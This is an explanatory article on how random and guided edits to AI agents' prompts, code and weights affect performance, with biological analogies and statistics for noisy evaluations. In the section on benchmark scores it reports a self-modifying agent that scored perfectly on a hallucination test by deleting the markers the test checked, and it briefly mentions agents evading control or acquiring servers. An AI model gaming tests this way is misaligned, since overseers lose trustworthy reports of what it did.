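# The distribution of fitness effects of random edits to AI agents' prompts, code and weights

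## What is a distribution of fitness effects, and what is it for an AI agent?

In evolutionary biology, the distribution of fitness effects describes how single mutations affect an organism's fitness, meaning its expected reproductive success. It covers what share of mutations kill the organism, harm it, have no effect on its fitness or help it, and how large the effects are. Evolutionary geneticists need it to explain how populations adapt, why genetic variation persists and when accumulating mutations endanger a population, according to *The distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a study of a single-celled alga.

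AI agents can be described in the same way. An AI agent is a language model and a program that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. Developers often change their agents, and some agents now change themselves. An edit is any change to an agent's prompt, code or model weights that produces a new version, and it is the counterpart of a mutation. The version before the edit is the parent, and the version after is the child. A lineage is a chain of versions, each an edited copy of the one before.

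### One hundred edited copies

In an invented example, an agent that repairs software bugs solves 120 of a fixed set of 200 test tasks, or 60%. Its developers make 100 copies, apply a single, different edit to each, and run them all on the same tasks. They decide beforehand to ignore any change of two percentage points or less.

| Class | Rule | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | The copy crashes or never returns an answer | 20 |
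| Harmful | The copy works but scores below 58% | 34 |
| Neutral | The copy scores between 58% and 62% | 41 |
| Beneficial | The copy scores above 62% | 5 |

The distribution includes the sizes of the effects as well as the number of copies of each kind. Suppose most of the harmful copies lost fewer than ten points, a few lost forty, and the five beneficial copies gained between three and nine. A histogram of these changes, with a separate bar for the fatal copies, is an estimate of this parent's distribution of fitness effects.

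Viability is the share of attempted edits that yield a working child, here 80%. The beneficial fraction, here 5%, is the share of all attempts, including failed ones, that raise fitness by more than the stated margin. For a parent *a*, a child *b*, a fitness measure *f* and a margin *m*, it is the probability that *b* works and *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*) > *m*. This fraction matters because selection can keep only the useful variants that edits produce. On average, a search finds one useful variant per 20 attempts at 5%, and one per 200 at 0.5%.

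Leaving out the failed edits makes the share larger. If the developers divided by the 80 working copies, they would report 6.25%, and the gap widens as more edits fail. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analyzed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the agents with better scores tend to become parents. On a benchmark of real software bugs, 49% of the attempts yielded a working agent, so any share calculated among working agents is about double the share among all attempts. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, 75% of the attempts yielded a working agent, so the share among working agents is only about a third higher.

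The neutral class needs a margin because a language model's output varies from run to run, so an unchanged agent may score 60% one day and 61% the next. Virologists handle the same problem statistically. In *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps*, a mutation counts as beneficial only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its fitness lies above the value for no effect, and as lethal only if the interval's upper limit is zero. Mutations that the data cannot distinguish from no effect count as neutral.

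Whether a change counts as neutral also depends on what the tests cover. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) define a neutral mutation as a random change to a program that doesn't alter its behavior on its test suite, and mutational robustness as the share of mutations that are neutral. In their example, a sorting routine sorts the left part of a list and then the right part. Swapping the two steps changes how the program runs but not its output. Other neutral changes may alter behavior that the tests don't cover.

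*Universal Features of Fitness Landscapes Across Fitness Landscape Models* (Lifschytz, 2025) defines the distribution of fitness effects as the fitness changes from all mutations accessible to a given genotype. It distinguishes this from another common usage, which covers only mutations that have already spread through a population. For agents, the equivalent of that second usage would be a changelog of the edits that developers kept. Such a changelog leaves out the failed edits, so nobody can calculate from it what fraction of edits are beneficial.

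### What counts as an edit in each part of an agent

An agent's prompt is the text of instructions that the model reads. An edit adds, removes or rewords some of that text, and a short edit can have a large effect. In one experiment, Rong He gave a small open model three lines of instructions for answering reasoning questions, then added three bad rules, including one to write counts in words. Accuracy on counting questions fell from 90% to 0% because the model now wrote "five" where the scoring required "5". Prompt edits rarely break an agent completely. In a later experiment with two small models, 952 of 972 rewritten instruction texts were viable.

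The scaffold is the program around the language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Many researchers call it a harness and count the prompt as part of it. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Salesforce system that evolves harnesses while the model stays frozen, distinguishes a skill layer (prompts, memory and stored knowledge) from a code layer (tools, control flow and the loop that runs the agent). An edit to the code layer is an ordinary change to source code. For example, three different failures in the Darwin Gödel Machine led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Unlike most prompt edits, a code edit can be fatal, because one misplaced symbol may prevent the program from starting.

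A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. A random edit usually means adding a small random number to many or all of them at once. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes 1,000 such edits to each of several open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The experimenter chooses the size of this noise, and with very little noise almost any edit would be neutral. Deleting a line, rewriting an instruction and adding noise to every weight each count as one edit, but they are not the same size in any obvious sense.

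An edit affects a lineage only if later versions inherit it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list what an agent could pass on: prompts, memories, tools, code, policies and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. A note that the agent writes to its memory counts as an edit if it is copied into every new instance, but not if it is lost at the end of the task.

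### Blind and guided edits

A blind edit is made without regard to whether it is likely to help. Schulte and colleagues made blind edits by deleting, copying and swapping program statements at random. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights is also a blind edit. A guided edit comes from a language model or a person trying to improve the agent. In DarwinX, the model proposing edits always works from evidence, such as a failed run, a stronger system's successful run, or a comparison of the agent's own passes and failures on one task.

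People usually ask about random edits because the concept comes from biology, where mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. Most of the evidence on AI agents concerns guided edits. The two kinds of edit can have very different distributions, so the fraction of beneficial edits in one is a poor estimate of the fraction in the other.

Random edits to a working program can also do less harm than intuition suggests. Schulte and colleagues found that over 30% of such edits were neutral. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that nearly all the programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory would crash or run forever, but this describes programs drawn at random from the space of all programs. An edit starts from a program that already works and usually stays close to it.

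Real guided edits often do harm, but theorists have sometimes been too optimistic about them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model an agent that generates several variants of itself and keeps the best. In the basic model, each variant closes a random fraction of the distance to the ideal behavior, so every variant is an improvement of uncertain size. The beneficial fraction is therefore 100% before any margin. This simplification is reasonable for comparing speeds of adaptation, which is the model's purpose.

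An edit can also be guided, in the sense that a particular failure prompted it, without being more likely to fix that failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually shows its editing process one task, drawn at random from those the parent agent failed. If that task steers the edit, the child agent should solve it more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, Rong He counted 12 in which the child solved the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The system asks for general improvements, so these edits may still have been useful in other ways.

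### Why there is no single number for AI agents

A distribution of fitness effects is specific to a combination of parent, edit method and fitness measure. Changing any of them changes the distribution, sometimes a great deal.

In Rong He's experiments with instruction texts, the fraction of beneficial edits depended on the parent. The same small model revised two parents, each time after seeing one failure, and the results were scored on the same 180 questions. One parent had the three clean lines of instructions and answered 79% correctly. Its working children scored 19.0 points lower on average, and only 4 of 30 attempts (13%) beat the parent. The other parent also had the three bad rules and started at 53%. Its children gained 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 attempts (75%) beat the parent. The second parent had both more room to improve and obvious faults to remove, and the experiment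 does not separate these two causes.

The edit method includes the choice of editor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine logs for the software-bug benchmark, viability was 49% when each agent edited itself and 33% when the original agent edited all its descendants. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews a close parallel in biology. When researchers altered the mix of mutations that bacteria produce, beneficial mutations became up to ten times rarer in some strains.

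Measured effects depend on how fitness is scored. For the same children, the 19-point loss above shrank to 9.8 points when the scoring let cut-off answers continue and accepted answers in other formats. The choice of tasks matters too. In *Neural Thickets*, a given random change to the weights tended to improve some tasks and degrade others, so the same edit can be beneficial on one task and harmful on another. (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reported gains but gets much the same from a frozen model by varying its outputs, selecting and voting, so the gains are weak evidence about the weights themselves.) The rule for sorting children also matters. Zhang and colleagues call a child an improver only if it solves everything its parent solved and something more, so a child that gains five tasks and loses one doesn't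 count, even though it scores higher than its parent.

A claim that "5% of edits help" is therefore incomplete without a description of the agent, how it was edited and how it was scored.

### Benchmark scores and reproductive success

In biology, fitness means reproductive success in a given environment. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they use stand-ins such as growth rate, though Lifschytz notes that these miss factors such as an organism's response to stress. In most AI experiments, the stand-in is a score on a fixed set of tasks. How well that score represents fitness depends on what determines which agents get copied.

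In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario in which an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends directly on its score. The chance is proportional to σ(10(*s* − 0.5))/(1 + *c*), where *s* is the agent's score, *c* is the number of children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20% and has the same number of children. But fitness depends on more than the score. An agent becomes less likely to be chosen again as it has more children, and an agent that edits itself leaves no descendants if its edits keep producing broken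 programs.

Harris builds this into the definition of a quantity he calls the lineage exponent, which a program's long-run success depends on. Fitness in his model is the amount of computing resource that humans allocate to a program's descendants. The lineage exponent is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of the descendants in each generation. The founder's own fitness hardly affects this figure, so a program with modest fitness that reliably designs good successors can outlast a much fitter program that doesn't.

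Scores can also fail to reflect what the breeder wanted. Lo and Zhao cite a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, meaning claims to have run a tool that never ran. It had removed the markers that the test relied on. The edit's score made it look beneficial, although it was harmful given what the developers intended. A milder form appears in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), where agents that write computer-checked proofs evolved against a benchmark that grew harder. Their success on held-out problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1% by generation 15, but with setbacks, because selection acted on the current benchmark. Scores may also miss rare faults. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that evaluators can judge complex agents only by observed behavior,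 which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures.

In an ecosystem scenario, an agent's score is even less closely tied to how much it gets copied. Rana and Singh list engagement, market performance, survival and evasion, alongside rewards and benchmarks, as pressures that could select among agents. An edit that helps an agent obtain a new server might not change its bug-fixing score, and an edit that raises the score by making the agent slower and more expensive might lose it users and therefore copies. Nearly all the available measurements on agents use scores, so they are evidence about persistence and copying only to the extent that scores determine which agents get copied.

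## What do theory and living organisms lead us to expect?

Long before biologists could measure how often random changes help an organism, they predicted it. They still use the prediction that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher's model represents an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* traits. The optimum is the point with the best combination of traits for the environment, and fitness falls with distance from it. The organism starts at distance *z* from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction, usually shifting every trait a little, and helps if it ends up closer to the optimum.

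Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the line that runs from the optimum out through the organism. The new squared distance is *z*² + *r*² + 2*zr* cos θ, which is less than *z*² only if cos θ < −*r*/2*z*. For a random direction in a space with many dimensions, cos θ is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore

1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

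where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

With 100 traits and *z* = 1, a mutation of size 0.1 has a 31% chance of helping, while one of size 0.4 has a 2% chance. With many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the optimum, so a large mutation mostly moves the organism sideways and leaves it farther from the optimum. Very small mutations help almost half the time, and mutations larger than 2*z* always leave the organism farther from the optimum.

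The model also predicts that beneficial mutations become rarer as an organism approaches the optimum. If *r* stays at 0.1 while *z* falls from 1 to 0.25, the chance that a mutation is beneficial drops from 31% to 2%. More traits also lower this chance. With 400 traits instead of 100, the 31% becomes 16%. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* recounts that theorists call the resulting slowdown in adaptation a "cost of complexity".

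Progress can be slow even when a large fraction of mutations are beneficial. Suppose selection keeps every improvement and discards everything else, again with 100 traits and *z* = 1. Mutations of size 0.01 help 48% of the time and mutations of size 0.12 only 27% of the time, but the larger ones make about five times as much progress per attempt on average. Mutations of size 0.4 make about as little progress as those of size 0.01 because so few of them help.

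Experiments with viruses support the prediction that organisms far from the optimum have more beneficial mutations. Silander and colleagues repeatedly passed φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, through populations of only three individuals, in which harmful mutations accumulate by chance. In these weakened lines 15% of mutations were beneficial, compared with almost none in lines kept at larger population sizes. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* describes a similar contrast in the speed of adaptation. An artificial virus, assembled from several isolates and never before required to grow in any environment, gained 54% in fitness over about 100 generations. A strain with a long laboratory history gained a statistically insignificant 7% in the same conditions.

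A new environment can also put an organism farther from its optimum. In *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance*, the average beneficial mutation in influenza had an estimated advantage of 2.6% with the drug oseltamivir and 1.6% without it, though the confidence intervals just touch. *Effect of Host Species on the Distribution of Mutational Fitness Effects* compares the same 20 mutants of a plant virus in different hosts. None was beneficial in tobacco, but 11 were in pepper and 10 were in tomato. Eight were lethal in tomato, and Fisher's smooth model has no separate category for lethal mutations.

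### How large are the benefits?

Fisher's formula predicts how often mutations help. The evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr, building on work by John Gillespie, derived how large the benefits should be. Orr assumed an organism that is already well adapted, so only a few of the versions one mutation away are fitter. The fitness values of those few come from the extreme upper tail of the distribution of possible values.

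Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, shows that many distributions, including the normal, have tails of nearly the same shape. If the average gap between the best and second-best values is *C*, the next gap averages *C*/2 and the one after that *C*/3, and each gap varies independently. The advantages of the fitter versions over the current one then follow an exponential distribution with mean *C*, whatever the shape of the rest of the original distribution. This means 63% of the advantages are smaller than average, and 5% are more than three times the average.

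The argument can fail in several ways. If the organism is poorly adapted, its better versions don't all lie in the extreme tail. If fitness has a hard upper limit, the tail may have another shape. Some measurements in bacterial viruses are consistent with a uniform distribution, in which large benefits are as common as small ones. Orr also assumes that the fitness of each version is an independent draw, but versions that differ by one mutation are usually similar.

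An exponential tail isn't strong evidence for Orr's explanation either. Lifschytz simulated adaptation in three standard models that violate the independence assumption, and the benefits still came to look exponential. For one of the models, a mathematical approximation gives a different curve, but it is hard to distinguish from an exponential in practice. *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect* (Barlukova and Rouzine, 2021) derives an exponential distribution from the dynamics of large populations, regardless of how the effects were distributed at the start. We can therefore be more confident in expecting many small benefits and a few large ones than in any particular explanation for that pattern.

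### Single mutations in viruses

In 2004, Sanjuán, Moya and Elena made one of the most direct measurements of how random mutations affect fitness. They introduced random single-letter changes into the genome of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, and compared each mutant's fitness with the original's. About 40% of the mutations were lethal, roughly 30% were harmful but not lethal, 27% were neutral, and only a few percent were beneficial.

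Similar experiments on other viruses also found many lethal mutations. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* reports that 41% of mutations were lethal in tobacco etch virus, 29% in the bacterial virus Qβ and 20% in φX174. Lethal mutations can also account for most of the average loss of fitness. In vesicular stomatitis virus, a random mutation reduces fitness by 48% on average, but one that leaves the virus viable reduces it by only 13%. The average effect of random edits can therefore greatly overstate the harm to a typical agent that still works after being edited.

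Few mutations are beneficial, but the share varies between organisms and methods. Early experiments found that none of the mutations tested in *E. coli* were beneficial, compared with 6% in yeast. Such experiments can accurately measure the effect of a single mutation only if it changes fitness by more than about 1%, so many of the mutations they class as neutral have small effects.

Natural selection can act effectively on much smaller effects, as long as they are well above 1/*N*, where *N* is the effective size of the population. Chance largely decides the fate of mutations below that level, so a mutation that is harmful in a large population can be neutral in a small one. Comparisons of DNA between species suggest that nearly 30% of the mutations that alter a protein are effectively neutral in humans and their close relatives, which have had small populations. In gut bacteria, with populations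 in the tens of millions, the figure is at most 2.8%.

### Fifty thousand generations of *E. coli*

Measuring how the distribution changes as a lineage improves requires samples from several points in its history. The best evidence comes from Richard Lenski's Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which began in 1988 and follows twelve populations of *E. coli* in a constant environment. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, took bacteria from several points in the experiment and inserted pieces of DNA at random places in their genomes. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. The researchers grew the mutants of each strain together and sequenced the mixture over time, measuring each mutant's fitness by how its frequency rose or fell.

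They followed one population closely at 2,000 and 15,000 generations, when fitness had risen by about 25% and 50%.

| Parent | Harmful | Neutral (remainder) | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 20.5% | 72.7% | 6.8% |
| 2,000 generations | 21.0% | 74.7% | 4.3% |
| 15,000 generations | 19.6% | 77.2% | 3.2% |

The fraction of insertions that were beneficial fell by half, while the harmful fraction barely changed. The table has no fatal column because bacteria with a fatal insertion never grow enough to enter the competition. The decline in beneficial insertions fits Fisher's model. The shape of the beneficial tail fits Orr's theory, since an exponential distribution described the benefits well in both evolved strains but not in the less adapted ancestor.

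The measured fraction of beneficial mutations depends heavily on the method. In a separate comparison, Couce and colleagues counted only mutations with an advantage above 3%, and the beneficial fraction fell from 0.9% in the ancestor to 0.5% after 50,000 generations. The closer study split each gene into five segments to detect smaller effects. It also showed a decline, but its beneficial fraction for the ancestor was more than seven times as high.

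The effects of individual mutations changed much more than the totals. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped after 2,000 generations; 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. One likely reason is that several mutations may help by shutting down the same process, so once one has done so, the others add no benefit. But most insertions that were beneficial at 2,000 generations had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor, so adaptation also created new opportunities for improvement. Because one edit's effect depends on which others are present, which is called epistasis, a list of edits that would help today's version is a poor guide to what will help a later one.

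The fraction of mutations that are harmful may not always stay constant. *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations* reports that the average effect of mutations became more harmful as yeast adapted to one environment, but not as it adapted to another.

### Self-copying programs in Avida

Avida, a platform that Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, lets researchers study the same questions in software. Its digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves, instruction by instruction, and compete for memory and processor time. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, a program that performs a task such as adding two numbers can earn extra processor time, which lets it reproduce faster. A program's fitness is therefore the rate at which it copies itself, and the tasks matter only because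 they affect that rate.

Mutations in Avida are blind edits. When a program copies itself, a random instruction sometimes replaces the correct one. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* distinguishes the instructions a program needs to replicate from those it needs to perform tasks. A program with damaged copying code can end up without descendants, while one with damaged task code may only lose the extra processor time it gets for performing tasks.

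*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports that some mutations in Avida's digital organisms have no effect on fitness, most of the others are harmful or lethal, and a few are beneficial. So the four classes of mutation found in viruses also appear in programs, which have no biochemistry. But a copying error in Avida swaps one valid instruction for another, so it can't cause the syntax errors that make some edits to ordinary code fatal.

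Experiments in Avida also showed that a lineage's success depends on how well it tolerates edits. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes an effect known as "survival of the flattest", in which slower but more robust programs tend to outcompete faster, fragile ones when mutation rates are high. In an invented example, program A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as program B, but 90% of A's mutations are harmful, compared with 40% of B's. If each copy carries *U* mutations on average, the share of copies without a harmful mutation is e^(−0.9*U*) for A and e^(−0.4*U*) for B. A therefore produces undamaged copies about 17% faster than B at *U* = 0.5, but B produces them about 10% faster than A at *U* = 1. Biologists later found the effect in viruses too.

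### Which assumptions carry over to software?

The expectation most likely to carry over to AI agents is that improvements become rarer as an agent approaches the best score its design allows. It assumes only that the parent agent is already good and that edits are made without foresight. A later section examines whether improvements do become rarer in AI systems. The fraction of edits that are beneficial should also rise again when the tasks change, as the fraction of beneficial mutations did for viruses in new hosts.

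Fisher's claim about small changes is harder to apply. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher's model leaves out the genotype and treats each mutation as a change in traits. For an agent, *r* is therefore the size of the change in behavior, not the number of characters edited. Rewriting a hundred lines of code comments, for instance, usually leaves behavior unchanged, so *r* is zero. Small random changes to an agent's weights fit Fisher's model better because weights are continuous, although nobody knows how many independent "traits" they control.

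*Monotonicity of fitness landscapes and mutation rate control* adapts the model to strings of symbols, where distance is the number of positions that differ from the ideal string. Suppose 50 letters are wrong in a DNA sequence of 1,000. A random change to one letter has a 5% chance of hitting a wrong letter and a one-in-three chance of correcting it if it does, so about 1.7% of changes help. If only 5 letters are wrong, about 0.17% of changes help. Code has far more possible symbols than DNA, so a random edit would be much less likely to help if only one program were correct. But many different programs do the same job, which is one reason so many random edits to ordinary software are neutral.

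Orr's exponential tail is a weaker guide to benchmark scores, because an agent can't solve more than 100% of its tasks, and on a test of 200 tasks the smallest possible gain is half a percentage point. The many tiny benefits the theory predicts would mostly register as no change. An agent's score also doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist, whereas biological fitness can. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the benefit of several well-known *E. coli* mutations changes with how common the mutants are. If agents competed for users or computing power, their reproductive success might also depend on how common they were.

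Making one kind of edit repeatedly can also leave fewer improvements of that kind to find. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) explain that beneficial mutations become scarce especially in the class of mutation an organism produces most often. By analogy, a developer who has long tuned an agent's prompt might find more improvements by changing the agent's tools.

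Of the assumptions in Fisher's model, random direction fails most clearly, because a guided edit is meant to move the agent toward the optimum. Even a slight lean in that direction can substantially raise the share of edits that help. With 100 traits and *z* = 1, if edits lean toward the optimum by an average of about six degrees from the perpendicular, that share rises from 31% to 69% for edits of size 0.1, and from 2% to 16% for edits of size 0.4.

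## How can the beneficial fraction be measured when test scores are noisy?

To find out whether AI agents follow the patterns seen in viruses and bacteria, researchers have to measure how edits change agents' scores. But even an unchanged agent's score varies from run to run. Because of this evaluation noise, a researcher who counts the edited copies that outscore the original can find many apparent improvements even when no edit helped.

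### The procedure

A sound measurement has six steps.

1. Choose a parent and keep it fixed. If each improved child replaces the parent, the results mix the distributions of several parents.
2. Describe the edit method, decide how many edits to make, and test every edit the method produces, including the unpromising ones.
3. Record every fatal edit.
4. Score every working child on the same tasks, under the same time and cost limits, and save the result for each task.
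5. Score the unchanged parent many times under the same conditions.
6. Report the number of fatal edits, a histogram of the other effects, the size of the noise, and the beneficial fraction for a margin set in advance.

Scoring the parent repeatedly gives an accurate baseline and shows how much scores vary when there is no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

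### What a score on 60 tasks can show

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, and the outcomes are independent. The standard error of its score is the score's typical distance from the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.4 × 0.6/60), or 6.3 percentage points.

Suppose the agent's developers make edits that have no effect. Even if they know that the parent's true success rate is 40%, or 24 of 60 tasks, about 55% of the children will score at least that high. About 44% will score higher, and about a quarter will score at least 5 points higher.

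An error in the parent's score is worse, because it shifts every comparison in the same direction. If the developers score the parent only once, 82% of these unimproved children will beat it if it happens to solve 20 tasks, but only 12% will if it solves 28. Averaging ten scores of the parent cuts the standard error of its score from 6.3 points to 2.0.

The formula includes random variation both in the agent's answers and in which tasks are on the test. If fitness means the score on one fixed set of tasks, only the variation in answers counts as noise. An agent that always solved the same 24 tasks would score 40% every time. The example assumes the opposite extreme, in which the agent has the same chance of solving each task.

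Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on 500 software bugs. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. On 60 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2 to 5 points.

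The variation remained at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. In one case, two such runs produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then worded one sentence differently. They went on to search different places, and only one fixed the bug.

### Separating real differences from noise

If the noise is independent of the edits' real effects, the variances add up:

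observed variance = real variance + noise variance.

Suppose edits to the 40% agent lower its true rate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With noise of 6.3 points, the children's scores will have a standard deviation of √(4² + 6.3²), or about 7.5 points. A researcher who observes the 7.5 and knows the noise can calculate the 4-point standard deviation of the true effects.

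Researchers can measure the noise by scoring the same edited agent repeatedly on the same tasks, since any differences between its scores are due to noise alone. If they score each agent *k* times and average the results, the variance of those averages across agents is the real variance plus 1/*k* of the noise variance.

Using the results for each task, rather than only the total scores, helps because it gives a more precise estimate of the noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), with five runs on 100 questions, the noise estimate based on individual questions had about one five-hundredth of the variance of the estimate based on totals.

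When researchers have only one score per agent, they must estimate the noise from other data. In the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, Rong He found a spread of 7.2 points in the score changes from parent to child, and estimated the noise at 3.3 points by assuming that the edits in a separate run had no real effect. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a real spread of about 6.4 points.

Noise doesn't bias the average effect of the edits, since lucky and unlucky scores cancel out. But it widens the distribution of measured effects, which inflates a small beneficial fraction. The table continues the example for a researcher who knows the parent's true rate.

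| Scores averaged per child | Noise (points) | Children that appear to gain over 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 9% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.0% |
| No noise | 0 | 0.6% |

When each child is scored only once, the apparent beneficial fraction is about 15 times the real one. A smaller margin reduces this overestimate. With no margin, 25% of children appear beneficial and 11% are.

### Comparing agents task by task

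Some tasks are harder than others, and parent and child usually find the same ones hard. If both attempt the same tasks, neither can look better by drawing an easier test. The researcher should then compare them task by task. Tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out, and the standard error of the difference is

√((*q* − *d*²)/*n*),

where *q* is the share of tasks on which their results differ and *d* is the difference between their scores.

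In the example with 60 equally uncertain tasks, two unrelated runs disagree on 48% of tasks, so the standard error of the score difference is 8.9 points. Pairing doesn't help there because the tasks don't differ in difficulty. If parent and child disagree on only 20% of tasks, the standard error falls to 5.8 points.

Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs, which reduce the remaining randomness. For a typical comparison of two models on a test of 164 programming problems, Wang gives a standard error of 6 points with neither technique, 4 with pairing alone, and 1 to 2 with both.

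Detecting small improvements still takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows their results for 500 tasks with typical noise and adds the same calculation for 60 tasks with the same noise per task.

| Real gain | Runs of each agent, 500 tasks | Runs of each agent, 60 tasks |
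|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 295 |
| 2 points | 9 | 74 |
| 5 points | 2 | 12 |
| 10 points | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are for comparing one child with its parent. If a researcher tests 40 children that have no real advantage, about one should pass as a significant improvement by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for the number of comparisons. A researcher can also analyze all the children together with a statistical model that separates their effects from differences between groups of questions, as in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

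Treating related tasks as independent also makes the standard error too small. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage could triple it. For a coding agent, several bugs from one project might form such a group.

### Why the best child looks too good

The child with the highest score was probably also lucky. If none of 40 edits has any effect, the highest of the 40 independent scores will on average be 2.16 standard errors above the parent's true rate of 40%, which is about 14 points on the 60-task test. With 16 children the gap is about 11 points, and with four it is 6.5.

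The bias remains when edits have real effects. In the example where the average edit lowers the score by 5 points, the best of 40 children will appear 11 points better than the parent. But only 29% of the variance in the children's scores is real, so only about 29% of the best child's 16-point lead over the average child is real. That puts its expected true rate slightly below the parent's.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in small models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. When every round of selection used the same 16 tasks, the models' final scores on those tasks were 13 to 20 points higher than on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

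The bias can hide a loss. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves prompts by rewriting them. With 16 school math problems used for selection, GEPA appeared to gain 6.2 points, but its final prompt was 0.9 points worse on the unused problems.

The remedy is to test the chosen child again. Rerunning it on the same tasks removes the luck of the first runs, and running it on new tasks also shows whether the edit helps only on the tasks used for selection. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

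Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split a limited set of new tasks many times to make fuller use of it. Each time, they use one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure the result, then they average over the splits.

Re-testing also reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the beneficial fraction. Suppose 5% of edits raise the agent's score from 40% to 50% and the rest do nothing. After one run on 60 tasks, 28% of the edited agents will score at least 5 points higher, but only about one in seven of those will be a real improvement. The researcher can spend most of the remaining runs on that 28%. But 18% of the real improvements will score too low to be in that group, so the researcher should also re-test a random sample of the others.

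The edits that a self-improving agent keeps are not a good substitute for this procedure. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small agents compared versions of their prompts on the same 40 tasks, in a setting with no large improvement to find. When they kept every edit that raised the score, they kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits showed no gain on separate tasks.

ZayxShawn's stricter rule treats the comparison as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each task where parent and child get different results is a bet of half the current stake on the child, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The agent adopts the edit only if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance if the child is no better.

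But strict rules can miss small, real improvements. None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang ran in complete self-improvement loops did better than keeping whichever version scored higher. The number of accepted edits can therefore overestimate the number of beneficial edits if the rule is loose, or underestimate it if the rule is strict.

### When no edit helps

If the true beneficial fraction is *b*, the chance that *n* independent edits include no beneficial one is (1 − *b*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *b* is about 3/*n*. If none of the *n* edits is beneficial, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that *b* is below about 3/*n*.

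If 40 edits produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the beneficial fraction is about 7.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 edits without a success. So a small experiment with no successes is weak evidence that improvements are rare. If 5% of edits were beneficial, 40 attempts would still produce no successes 13% of the time.

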